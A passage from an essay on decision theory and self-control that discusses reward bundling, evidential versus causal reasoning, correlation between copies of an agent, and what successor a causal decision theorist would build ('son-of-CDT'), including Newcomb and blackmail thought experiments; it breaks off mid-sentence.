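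Rats show the effect of bundling without any instructions. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let eight rats choose between smaller, sooner and larger, later amounts of sugar solution. In one condition each lever press delivered the chosen reward once, and in the other it delivered the reward three times in a row. When the two options were close to equally attractive, the rats chose the larger, later reward more often if each press delivered three rewards. After 36 bundled sessions they also tended to be more patient with single rewards, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Rats presumably don't reason about precedents, and they didn't need to here because one press determined all three rewards. The experiment suggests that adding up delayed rewards is a basic process that doesn't depend on culture or calculation. It doesn't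 test whether a creature can give later rewards weight in a present choice by predicting its own behaviour.

In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues studied whether addiction is associated with a failure to see choices as parts of a sequence. Their subjects were students at the University of Cape Town, half of them smokers. Each student first reported the smallest reward in one day that they strictly preferred to a fixed, larger reward in ten days. The students then faced this choice for real money four times, two weeks apart, though they had expected to face it between four and six times. Smokers became more patient when they had to make the whole series of choices at once, and also when the experimenters suggested that their first choice indicated how they would choose later. Non-smokers responded to neither. One explanation is that non-smokers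 already thought of the choices as a series, so the suggestion gave them no new information. But the experiment didn't measure how they thought about the choices, and they may instead have been less sensitive to bundling.

The body of evidence is small. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues observe in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (2018) that economists have modelled hyperbolic discounting and bargaining between selves at length but have neglected bundling. In his 2012 paper, Ainslie calls the controlled research tenuous but promising, and says the best evidence for his theory may be that it needs fewer assumptions than its rivals. He also notes that people asked about their own willpower rarely mention test cases, so he relies on thought experiments to bring out the reasoning.

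### Whether a sign is a reason

Even if people do reason as Ainslie says, they may be making a mistake. The philosopher Michael Bratman raises this objection in "Planning and Temptation". If the smoker's refusal tonight doesn't bring about her later refusals, it only gives her evidence that they will happen, and evidence about what she will do later is not a reason to do anything now. She would be refusing a cigarette she wants in order to receive good news about herself, even though her later choices would be the same if she smoked.

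The objection rests on a distinction between two questions, which Hieronymi (2026) sets out in a different context in *Prediction and Decision*. Evidence bears on whether someone will do a thing, while practical reasons bear on whether to do it. A tennis player may predict that she will lose because her opponent is better, or decide to lose because someone has bribed her, and no amount of evidence for the prediction turns it into a decision. Hieronymi allows that predictions can play a part in decisions. For example, a person may become a whistle-blower partly because she is confident that her resolve will last. But the whistle-blower already has her prediction when she chooses, and uses it as a premise. Ainslie's smoker would be choosing in order to end up with a more favorable prediction, which is what Bratman objects to.

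Bratman prefers to explain resistance to temptation through the stability of plans. In one version, which Bratman (2005) calls the "intention stability strategy", the rational choice in some cases of temptation depends mainly on the agent's policy of action and not on how she ranks the options at that moment. Ainslie replies that explaining resistance by non-reconsideration leaves out the cases that most need explaining. People often reconsider with the drink in front of them, fully aware of what they are giving up, and still refuse. Some make the resolution on the spot, so they have no earlier plan to protect. This is a good point against relying on non-reconsideration, but it doesn't answer Bratman's objection, because a person could reconsider with full awareness and still be wrong to treat a sign as a reason.

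Ainslie's own mechanism suggests a better reply. If a lapse tonight destroys tomorrow's confidence, refusing protects that confidence, and a CDT agent can value this effect. The strength of this reason to refuse depends on how much influence one refusal actually has.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed doubts that a present choice has much effect on later ones, but he still defends self-control. His argument appears in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, a collection edited by José Luis Bermúdez, and Pettigrew's review of the book summarises it using another contributor's example. A worker takes a coffee break to watch one episode of a television programme. When it ends she wants to watch a second, though before the break she wanted to stop after one, and she will later wish she had. She expects the same temptation at every coffee break for years. When tempted, she would most like to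 watch the second episode today and stop after one on every other day. Ahmed doubts that stopping today would cause her to stop in future, but he thinks it is probably evidence that she will. CDT therefore recommends watching the second episode, while EDT may well recommend going back to work.

Ahmed accepts all of Bratman's description of the case but denies his conclusion. For an evidential decision theorist, the reason to choose an act is that it would be good news. The dispute is then the same as the one between one-boxers and two-boxers, with the agent's own future in place of the opaque box. Functional decision theory would agree with EDT only to the extent that the worker goes through the same calculation at each break.

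Pettigrew notes that someone convinced by EDT can conclude that rationality sometimes requires resisting temptation, and that someone already convinced of this requirement can take it as support for EDT. The second inference is weaker, because there are other ways to explain the requirement. Two contributors to the same volume, Johanna Thoma and Alfred Mele, distinguish what a person feels moved to do from what she judges best. On their view, the worker never stops judging it best to go back to work, and she should follow that judgment whether or not doing so is evidence about what she will do tomorrow.

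### "Just this once"

Anyone who reasons from precedent can avoid following it by treating the present choice as an exception. In the example with three choices, always waiting was worth 53.5 and always taking the 40 was worth 50.3, but taking the 40 today and waiting on the other two occasions would be worth 40 + 12.5 + 7.7 = 60.2. The person therefore does best, as she values the outcomes today, if she can make an exception now without affecting her later choices.

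Sometimes she can make an exception. Suppose today is New Year's Eve, and she is certain that taking the 40 tonight is evidence only about what she will do on later New Year's Eves. At today's values, waiting next New Year's Eve instead of taking the 40 would gain her only about 0.16, and the gains from fifty such evenings would total less than 1. Waiting tonight would lose her 6.7, so an EDT agent with her preferences should take the 40.

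It is hard for her to be certain that one exception won't lead to others. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who allows herself a drink on New Year's Eve, then sees that she could make the same exception for her birthday, other people's birthdays, and Saturdays. The reason for a choice affects what it is evidence of. If she drinks because it is New Year's Eve, and would not have found another excuse, she has learned little about what she will do on ordinary evenings. If she wanted a drink and went looking for a reason, she has learned that she can find one, and she will be just as able to find one next week. In the worked example, the exception is a mistake if it lowers her chance of waiting on each of the next two occasions by more than about 0.67. With ten choices in the series, a drop of 0.29 is enough. Because she is judging her own motives while tempted, she is likely to underestimate the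 drop.

Some psychologists have proposed that thinking about a series of choices can weaken self-control. A person who knows she will choose between a healthy breakfast and a tasty one every day this week may have the tasty one today because she expects to choose the healthy one tomorrow. On Ainslie's theory, this happens when she is aware of the later choices but doesn't treat today's choice as evidence of what she will choose later.

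A clear boundary makes such exceptions harder to justify. The line between some smoking and none is obvious, as it is for drinking, but a dieter has to eat something and can always redraw the line. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recovered, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept the weight off. The comparison is suggestive at best, since hunger and metabolism also make it hard to keep weight off. He gives a similar explanation of why Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to admit that they are helpless against drink. Someone who trusts her willpower may make an exception and expect to trust it almost as much afterwards, whereas a member who believes that any exception will end in loss of control sees every drink as a threat to her whole sobriety.

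## The claim that linked choices can never come apart

Someone who smokes "just this once" is trying to detach tonight's choice from her later ones, and she may fail because the reasoning that produced one exception can produce another. A more general argument would make every such attempt fail. Suppose an agent's choices today and tomorrow come from the same decision procedure, and the agent would like to make them independent. It could vow to decide differently tomorrow, toss a coin, or rewrite its own code. But it would be using the procedure it wants to escape to choose any of these steps. The argument has four steps:

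1. Both choices are outputs of one procedure.
2. A decision to break the link between them is also an output of that procedure.
3. So if one instance of the procedure (one run of it, on a particular day or in a particular copy) takes a step to break the link, every other instance takes the matching step.
4. So no instance can break the link from within.

The conclusion could mean three things:

- Two runs of the same function on the same input never give different outputs. This is true, but it covers few of the choices that a real agent makes on different days.
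- An agent that rewrites itself will leave behind a successor that still acts on its parent's links. This is a claim about self-modification, and the four steps don't settle it.
- The correlation between an agent's choices never fades. This is false in general.

The argument is most persuasive when the agents are exact copies.

### Exact copies

Imagine two copies of a deterministic program in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. They will get ten million dollars if they write different words, but they can't. If one copy decides at the last second to write "down" instead of "up", so does the other. Letting them talk wouldn't help, because each would receive the same message it was sending.

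*Notes on Can you control the past* adds that when an algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which run is really you. On this view, a single algorithm decides what happens in both rooms, so it is a mistake to picture one copy trying to get away from the other. But the result doesn't depend on any view about personal identity, because a function has one output for each input, so two runs with the same input must give the same output.

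An agent's runs at different times must also produce the same choice, provided that nothing the agent can observe has changed. Sleeping Beauty's two wakings meet this condition because the drug removes her memory of Monday. If a prize required her to choose differently on the two days, she could not win it without a chance device. A program restored from a backup and given yesterday's input would likewise repeat yesterday's choice.

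Ordinary agents don't meet the condition, because tomorrow's self remembers today. Its choice may still match today's. For example, someone who bases passwords on website names and settles unclear cases on a whim may find that she has the same whims a year later. But nothing guarantees this, and a small difference in input can change the choice. Suppose one of two near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma sees a light showing that the other has already chosen. It may think "I can't affect that now" and defect, though it would have cooperated without the light. A later self is always in this position, because it remembers that the earlier one has already chosen.

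### What memory does to the link

For an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), remembering an earlier act removes the link back to it. In the earlier example, where Anna doesn't know whether she is thrifty or a spender, the strength of the link from Monday's choice to Tuesday's, d, is 0.64. If she forgot overnight what she had done, the link would be just as strong in the other direction, and saving on Tuesday would be good evidence that she had saved on Monday. But suppose she remembers saving on Monday. Then:

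P(saved Monday | saves Tuesday, and remembers) = 1

P(saved Monday | spends Tuesday, and remembers) = 1

The backward d is 0 because her memory screens off Monday's choice from Tuesday's. Once she remembers what she chose on Monday, her choice on Tuesday gives her no further information about it. The forward link still held when she chose on Monday. So the link holds from the earlier self's standpoint but not from the later self's, even though nobody did anything to break it.

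Memory screens off only what the agent remembers. Suppose a stranger offers an agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago implied that it would raise its hand now, and someone else offers it $1,000 to keep its hand still. The agent doesn't know what that earlier state implied. For an EDT agent, raising its hand is excellent evidence that the condition held, so it raises its hand. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) does the same, because it takes itself to be determining what its own procedure outputs, which was already implicit in the earlier state. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) keeps its hand still. A link to an unseen fact about the past, such as a predictor's sealed forecast, can therefore survive even though the link to a remembered act does not. (The theories divide differently if the agent can see the result of the forecast,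 as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.)

Anna's forward link also weakens as she learns about herself. Suppose her type is still the only thing that connects her choices. The table shows how strongly her next choice bears on the one after it, given what she remembers:

| What Anna remembers | Probability that she is thrifty | d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Saving once | 0.90 | 0.39 |
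| Saving twice | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Saving twice, then spending | 0.90 | 0.39 |

After saving twice, she is so confident of her thrift that one more choice would barely change her forecast. If she then spends, she becomes unsure again, and most of the correlation between her choices returns. Her disposition has been the same throughout, so a correlation can fade and recover without any change in the procedure behind the choices.

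### A button that rewrites the agent

An agent that wanted to break a link might try to rewrite itself. In the twin dilemma from earlier, each twin gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In this version, each twin finds a button before choosing that would turn whoever presses it into an agent that always defects. A twin that doesn't press the button will cooperate.

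Let m be the probability that the other twin makes the same decision about pressing. For an EDT agent, the expected utilities are:

Don't press: m × 3 + (1 − m) × 0 = 3m

Press: m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5 = 5 − 4m

Not pressing is better only if 3m is greater than 5 − 4m, which means m must be above 5/7, or about 71%. This is the same threshold as for cooperating when there was no button. The button only moves the dilemma one step earlier, with pressing in place of defecting. Against an exact twin, m is 1, so pressing yields 1 and not pressing yields 3. The argument is right that an agent can't use the button to take advantage of an exact twin that has a button too.

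But the button does break the link. Suppose both twins press. Each will now defect whatever the other does, so someone who knows about the rewrites learns nothing about one twin's choice from the other's. The twins still act alike, but they are no longer linked. *Conditions for superrationality motivated cooperation* discusses an agent, Alice, who cooperates because she believes that her decision and Bob's depend on each other. Bob would in fact cooperate whatever she did, so their mutual cooperation is a coincidence, and her belief doesn't turn it into a link. (Armstrong's self-confirming linkings are different, because both players base their choices on the belief.) If every instance takes the matching step, one instance can't break the link alone, but the link can still break once they have all taken the step.

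The argument also assumes that every instance faces the decision about breaking the link. Suppose only one twin finds a button, and the other will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the first doesn't press it. Not pressing is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If pressing lowers that probability to 0.6, pressing is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so an EDT agent presses. It would refrain only if pressing lowered the probability below 0.425. A twin that never sees a button faces a different problem, so the first twin's decision to press may be fairly weak evidence of what the other will do.

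With one agent at two times, the symmetry is weaker still. Suppose Anna can rewrite herself on Monday so that from Tuesday onwards she always saves. She makes no second decision on Tuesday about rewriting herself that has to match Monday's, because her old decision procedure is no longer running. Her decision on Monday controls what she does on Tuesday causally, as signing a contract would, and a CDT agent would count this influence too. Tuesday's choice no longer depends on what she does with her money on Monday, so she could spend her £50 that evening without making it any less likely that she saves on Tuesday. Without the rewrite, spending on Monday would have been evidence that she was less likely to save on Tuesday.

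Other people may or may not update their forecasts when Anna rewrites herself. A forecaster who relies on her spending record will misjudge her until she has built up a new one. A forecaster who understands how she made decisions before the rewrite may have foreseen it, and so may predict the new Anna correctly. The argument is partly right, because the decision to rewrite came from the old procedure, and whoever could predict that procedure could predict the decision.

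### One procedure with different outputs

The claim that every instance takes the "matching" step also suggests that instances of one procedure must act alike. Wei Dai devised a case in which they should act differently. An agent learns that someone has just copied it and given the two copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy can see its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

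Dai's original version of updateless decision theory (UDT) fails here because it considers one input at a time. In McAllister's notation, it relies on a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world runs in way E if the algorithm returns output Y on input X. So copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, and the copies get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses A, so both options look equally good and copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way, so both choose A and again get nothing.

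Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, compares whole policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 does | Copy 2 does | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies break the tie by the same rule, such as taking whichever comes first on the list, so both choose "A if 1, B if 2". Each copy then uses its number only to see which action the policy assigns, so the copies act differently even though they share a procedure and a policy.

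The original version can also reach the right answer if M has suitable values. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, each makes the choice the other expects. But these beliefs already contain the solution, and each copy would be treating the other's choice as fixed, as a CDT agent would. Dai concluded that considering logical links is not always enough to produce a good result, even among copies of a single agent.

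An agent choosing on different days can use the date in place of the number. Anna could follow the policy "save on Mondays and spend on Tuesdays". She would then act differently on the two days, but her choices would still be linked by that policy.

A defender of the argument could agree with all of this and reply that the copies' choices are still linked, because both are values of one function and the agent chose the whole function at once. Logical facts don't change over time, so the function gives each input the same output tomorrow as today, including inputs that contain memories, lights or buttons. The policy already covers any new input, so receiving one doesn't let the agent escape the policy.

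This is true of the function. If Anna were a program and kept a backup from before her rewrite, anyone who ran the backup on Friday would get the output the old program would always have given for that input. Her rewrite replaced the function that controls her but didn't change the old function itself. The question, however, was about Anna's choices, and a fixed policy can include the instruction "press the button on Monday". After she presses it, a different function produces her choices, so the fact that the old one stays the same no longer links them.

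The reply also suits an updateless agent better than an evidential one. An updateless agent still considers the link between its current choice and Monday's even when it remembers what it did on Monday, whereas an EDT agent updates on the memory. Each agent may be running a single unchanging procedure, but whether the backward link affects its decision depends on whether that procedure updates on what it remembers.

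### Chance devices

Tossing a coin is a simpler way to decorrelate. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which a player and its exact copy each pick heads or tails. Any definite choice wins the first game, where they must pick the same side, and loses the second, where they must pick different sides. Classical game theory treats these as the same game because swapping the labels on one player's options turns one into the other, but for exact copies the labels determine whether a definite choice wins or loses.

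In the second game, the copies do best by choosing at random, which wins half the time if their coins are independent. Both decide, for the same reason, to toss a coin, so their decisions about how to choose are perfectly linked, but the resulting choices are independent. This is a counterexample to the argument, because each copy takes the matching step and that step breaks the link between their choices.

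It works only if the coins are independent. If identical copies in identical surroundings get identical results from their random number generators, they lose the second game every time. If their coins are independent and they can exchange messages, they can win much more than half the time. A commenter on the essay points to a method that computer scientists use to choose a leader among identical machines. Each copy tosses a coin n times, sends the results to the other as an n-digit binary number, and picks heads if its number is lower. The numbers differ with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 99.9% for ten tosses.

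An agent that chooses on different days can more easily make its choices by independent chance, since Monday's coin toss and Tuesday's are separate events. An exception would be a program that restarts its random number generator from the same starting value each morning. If Anna lets a fair coin decide on half of all Tuesdays, chosen at random, her d falls from 0.64 to 0.32, and if the coin decides every Tuesday, it falls to 0.

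Whether linked agents should want this depends on the payoffs. Suppose exact twins with independent coins both cooperate with probability p in the twin dilemma. Each can expect

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

Each twin's expected payoff rises until p = 1, so the twins do best to always cooperate. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 5p − 3p², which is highest at p = 5/6. Each twin would then defect one time in six and average about 3.08 instead of 3. The twins would gain from sometimes acting differently, and because they think alike, they would both see this.

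### Successors and their parents' links

Applied to self-modification, the thesis is that an agent can't escape its links by building a successor, because it will design the successor to respect them. This depends on what the agent would choose to build, and a successor can have different links from its builder.

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* gives an example. Omega, the predictor, runs a program to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The agent's program receives two numbers as input, and if they are equal, Omega has run the agent's own code on that same input. The agent then seems to have the usual reason to take one box, because its output and Omega's result come from the same computation. But a programmer writing the agent's code in advance should make it always take both boxes, because how she writes it doesn't affect which program Omega runs. Compared with code that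 takes one box when the numbers are equal, code that always takes both gains $1,000 in some cases and loses nothing in the others.

The program is linked to Omega's result and the programmer is not, so the act the program rates best differs from the one the programmer would write into it. An agent that rewrites itself is in the programmer's position. It judges possible successors by the links it has when it rewrites itself, but the successor may have gained some links and lost others by the time it acts.

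Suppose the parent does tell its successor to cooperate with everyone whose choices were once linked to the parent's. The successor might follow this as a fixed instruction, as Bob does when he cooperates with Alice. It would then be acting on its parent's links without having those links itself. Whether an evidential decision theorist would build such a successor (son-of-EDT) depends on that theorist's preferences, and can't be inferred from the fact that the old procedure made the decision to build it.

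### How links weaken with learning and drift

Work on evidential cooperation in large worlds treats the loss of correlation as a practical problem. It suggests that a very large universe contains many agents who reason alike, and that each has reason to help the others because its decision to help is evidence that they will help too. Finnveden, among others, has examined how knowledge can destroy this kind of influence. If a distant civilization already knew everything we had done, its own choices would give it no further evidence about our acts. Its knowledge would screen off our acts, just as Anna's memory screens off Monday.

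Some of these writers therefore see a case for committing early, while the correlation is still strong. They also expect that anyone who wants to cooperate in this way must either adopt some form of updatelessness or decide when to stop learning about other civilizations. These precautions would be pointless if links could never weaken. The same writers allow that agents may fall into clusters, with each agent's choices correlated only with those of others in its cluster.

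A person's way of deciding can also drift over the years. Suppose an agent's choice each year is linked to the previous year's with a d of 0.9, that it is otherwise equally likely to choose either way, and that nothing else connects the years. The links multiply, so d is 0.9² = 0.81 over two years and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, over ten. Suppose also that a later self takes the twin's place in the twin dilemma, where the threshold of 5/7 for a matching choice corresponds to a d of 3/7, or about 0.43. If the agent cared only about its own payoff, and its later self did not know what it had chosen, then under evidential decision theory it should cooperate with its self eight years ahead, where d is just above the threshold, and defect against its self nine years ahead.

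## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

A successor's choices can be linked to the rest of the world differently from its builder's choices, so what an agent would build depends on which links it considers. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only the effects of its acts. But rewriting itself is also an act, and a CDT agent can have a reason to abandon CDT if doing so would change what other people predict about it.

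### Why it would rewrite itself

Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor, Omega, will examine the agent tonight. The agent can keep its decision procedure or change only what it does in Newcomb's problem, so that it takes just the opaque box. Yudkowsky compares these options in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The change, like a contract signed before the prediction, would cause Omega to fill the box, so CDT favours changing by the full difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

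The agent could try to bind itself by outside force instead, but it would then have a reason to undo the binding. Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, imagines a CDT agent that pays an assistant $100 at 7am to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Omega comes at 7:30. If someone unexpectedly offers at 8am to send the assistant away for another $100, the agent accepts, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes both boxes and ends up with $800. An agent that had replaced its decision procedure would refuse the 8am offer.

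The case for rewriting assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Someone who valued clear thinking above any sum of money would refuse to change. It also assumes that the agent might meet a predictor afterwards. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers, so a rewrite that costs $1 is worth making if the chance of meeting such a predictor is more than about one in a million.

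### The 7am formula

The agent would also want its successor to do well in other problems of this kind, without having to list them in advance. For an agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am, Yudkowsky describes the successor, son-of-CDT, as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family of theories that includes functional decision theory (FDT).

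Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, and its successor will choose its boxes at 9am. Omega, who is right 99% of the time, scans the agent at either 6am or 8am. Either way, Omega allows for the possible rewrite in its prediction.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7am and Omega scans it at 8am. The rewrite affects what Omega finds, so the agent calculates the same expected payoffs for Newcomb's problem as an evidential decision theorist would, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. It therefore writes a successor that one-boxes.

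If the scan was at 6am, the rewrite can't affect it, so the agent reasons like any other two-boxer and writes a successor that takes the extra $1,000. Omega will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the box empty. On average, the three kinds of agent receive:

| | Omega scans at 6am | Omega scans at 8am |
|---|---|---|
| CDT throughout | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT until 7am, then son-of-CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 |
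| FDT throughout | $990,000 | $990,000 |

At 7am, the CDT agent would rather become son-of-CDT than remain CDT or become FDT. After an 8am scan, son-of-CDT leaves $1,000 behind even though its choice can no longer change what is in the box. A CDT successor would take the $1,000 but do worse overall. Unlike FDT, son-of-CDT ignores a link through shared computation if the link is too old, so after a 6am scan it gets $1,000 more than an FDT successor would, whatever Omega had predicted.

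The successor may not know when Omega scanned it. Judged from 7am, one-boxing gains $979,000 if the scan was at 8am and loses $1,000 if it was at 6am. The successor should therefore one-box unless it is more than about 99.9% sure that the scan happened before 7am.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the successor more generally. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t wants every later choice to be the one that would have been best according to the causal suppositions it could make at t. In symbols, its successor follows the policy f with the highest value of

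EU(f) = Σₛ P(s | do(successor follows f)) · u(f, s)

where the probabilities are those the agent had at 7am. The successor keeps to this standpoint however late it acts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, it would pay a driver who had judged its intentions after 7am, even though it was already safely in town.

The same division appears in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. If someone copies the agent after 7am, both copies have the new procedure, so they cooperate and get 3 each. If someone copies it at 6am, each copy can rewrite itself at 7am but treats the other's rewrite as something it can't influence, so both write successors that defect and they get 1 each. This happens even though the two copies make identical changes to themselves and want the same things as the agent in the first case. Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to the time from which each agent works out the consequences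 of its choice.

### Causal dependence and the clock

The clock times are a simplification of the real condition, which is whether the prediction depends causally on the rewrite. Suppose Omega makes its prediction at noon, using a copy of the agent's code saved at 6am. The prediction comes after the rewrite, but it would have been the same whatever the agent had written at 7am, so son-of-CDT two-boxes. Distance can have the same effect. If a predictor ten light-hours away makes its prediction at noon, nothing the agent does at 7am can reach it in time.

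Son-of-CDT can therefore treat two equally reliable predictors differently. Suppose one has watched the successor for a week, while the other has only the 6am copy and has worked out from it what the agent would turn into. Son-of-CDT one-boxes for the first and two-boxes for the second, whereas an FDT agent one-boxes for both.

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* states the rule in causal terms. The successor acts as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation. Any agents it builds keep its own creation as their cutoff. If son-of-CDT is created at 7am and writes a successor at noon, the cutoff stays at 7am, because moving it to noon would give up the gains from predictors who examined the agent in between.

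Some predictions are made before the agent has any chance to modify itself to influence them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. In that case, CDT recommends two-boxing from the standpoint of every moment in the agent's life.

### Retro blackmail

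Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to show how much it can cost to ignore old links. A researcher has a copy of the original source code of a wealthy computer program. She can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million. She is cautious, and will release the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay. Before she decides, the program has a chance to rewrite itself. She knows this and includes it in her forecast, which she makes from the original code. Suppose her forecasts are always right. The program's results are:

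| | She releases the virus | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Program pays if blackmailed | −$100 million | $0 |
| Program refuses if blackmailed | −$150 million | $0 |

The program would do best to make itself refuse to pay, because the researcher would foresee this and not release the virus. But a CDT program treats the probability q that she releases it as fixed, because her forecast comes from the old code. It expects to lose $150q million if it makes itself refuse and $100q million if it stays willing to pay. It therefore stays willing to pay, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the program loses $100 million.

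An agent that has already become son-of-CDT pays too. Its original code is older than any rewrite, so it treats its link to the researcher's forecast as one from before its dividing line. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent might spend money to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it expects a patch that made it refuse to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch.

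If the researcher had instead copied the code after the rewrite, son-of-CDT would refuse and she would leave it alone. Links from before the rewrite can still matter years later, because anyone who keeps a copy of the original code can use it to set up a new problem.

The case depends on the researcher using only the old code. If she were going to read the new code before deciding, the rewrite would influence her decision, so a CDT agent would rewrite itself to refuse. This gives her a reason not to read the new code.

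### Whether the formula is right

One commenter argued that a CDT agent would build a full LDT successor. If the CDT agent wanted to make as many paperclips as possible and could hand control to another agent, a full LDT agent would earn more from predictors who had formed their views before the handover, and so could make more paperclips. The reply was that a CDT agent doesn't count those earnings as an effect of its choice. After a 6am scan, Omega's prediction is already made, and a two-boxing successor collects $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The commenter then accepted that the argument had assumed Omega would update its prediction when the new agent appeared. Under that assumption, the prediction would depend on the handover, and the formula would recommend one-boxing too.

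A more serious objection is that the best successor depends on which problems the agent expects. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes a box that contains a million dollars only if the predictor believes the agent will choose by alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected this problem would write the alphabetical rule into its successor, at least for that occasion. In a harsher version, a superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses alphabetically, and the agent adds a rule that applies for one hour on one morning in 2109. A predictor could also leave the box empty for every FDT agent. Since an environment can reward or punish any procedure, critics say son-of-CDT could be almost anything.

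This seems right about CDT agents in general. The formula can still hold for a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls "decision-determined", where the result depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reaches its decision. The agent needn't know which problems within this class it will face, but for problems outside it, the agent has to weigh which procedures other agents are likely to reward.

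A similar dispute concerns bargaining. Suppose two agents can divide $10, but get nothing unless they agree. If an LDT agent is certain to refuse any share below $9, a CDT agent that knows this will settle for $1. Now suppose the LDT agent chose its policy by studying the CDT parent. Defenders of the formula expect son-of-CDT to do no better, because the parent believes its choice of successor can't change that policy. One critic replied that the LDT agent would need to know where the successor came from. A successor that hid its origins, or left the other side unsure of them, might get a better deal, and a CDT parent could arrange this by ordinary causal means.

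### Being rewarded for a disposition

Causal theorists deny that a reason to abandon CDT is a reason to think it false. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argue that if a good predictor rewards irrational behaviour, irrational people will end up richer. The philosopher James Joyce makes the point with two characters. Rachel takes an extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich because a psychologist predicted her refusal. Rachel can admit that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, but in Joyce's words she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

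The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says the commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. On this view, making oneself a one-boxer can be rational even though one-boxing would be irrational for anyone who still had a choice. The alphabetical box gives this position some support, since few people would conclude from the million dollars that choosing alphabetically is rational.

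Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's problem is different because Omega rewards one-boxing whatever the reason for it. Someone who one-boxes because of FDT gets the same million as someone who does so because of alphabetical order. He accepts that no procedure outperforms CDT if results depend only on acts the agent has actually performed. He objects that Rachel treats her type as a fixed fact about herself, like a gene, when it is the choice her decision procedure produces. If her procedure took into account all the consequences of being that type, she would be a different type.

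The causalist's position is consistent, since an agent can have a good reason to make itself act irrationally later. But it requires one theory of rational choice and another of which procedure a rational agent would want to have. Yudkowsky considers it an advantage of LDT that a single theory covers both. He doesn't treat this as decisive, and jokes that "Alphabetical Decision Theory" would also choose itself, since it comes before both of its rivals in the alphabet. Son-of-CDT wouldn't rewrite itself either, so the fact that an agent would keep its own procedure can't show that the procedure is rational.

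### One-boxing without a rewrite

A CDT agent may have a reason to one-box without changing itself at all. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, an agent looking at the two boxes can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes Omega to give the real agent a million dollars. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, an agent that thinks the two equally likely finds one-boxing better by

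0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A probability of about 0.1% of being the simulation would be enough, if a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. The time of the scan no longer matters, because an agent that thinks it is 9am may be part of a simulation that Omega is running at 6am. The same reasoning could protect the blackmailed program. Suppose the researcher simulates its response to her demand, and the program assigns a 50% probability to being that simulation. Refusing would save $100 million if it is the simulation and cost $50 million if it isn't, for an average gain of $25 million.

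Imperfect predictors complicate the calculation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. An agent facing the boxes might put its chance of being a simulation at a quarter or a third, depending on its answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but it should one-box either way. Many predictors don't run simulations, but they suggest that an agent should perhaps count anything that reliably acts like it as a possible version of itself. A causal theorist who rejects this suggestion gains nothing from the proposal when facing a predictor that doesn't run simulations.

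Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends. Let p be the probability with which the agent performs some act, and let F(p) be the resulting probability that a predictor or twin makes the matching choice. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility from the standpoint before the problem begins, counting evidential links as well as causal ones. CDT endorses a policy if an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal gain in doing anything else. Their results depend on F:

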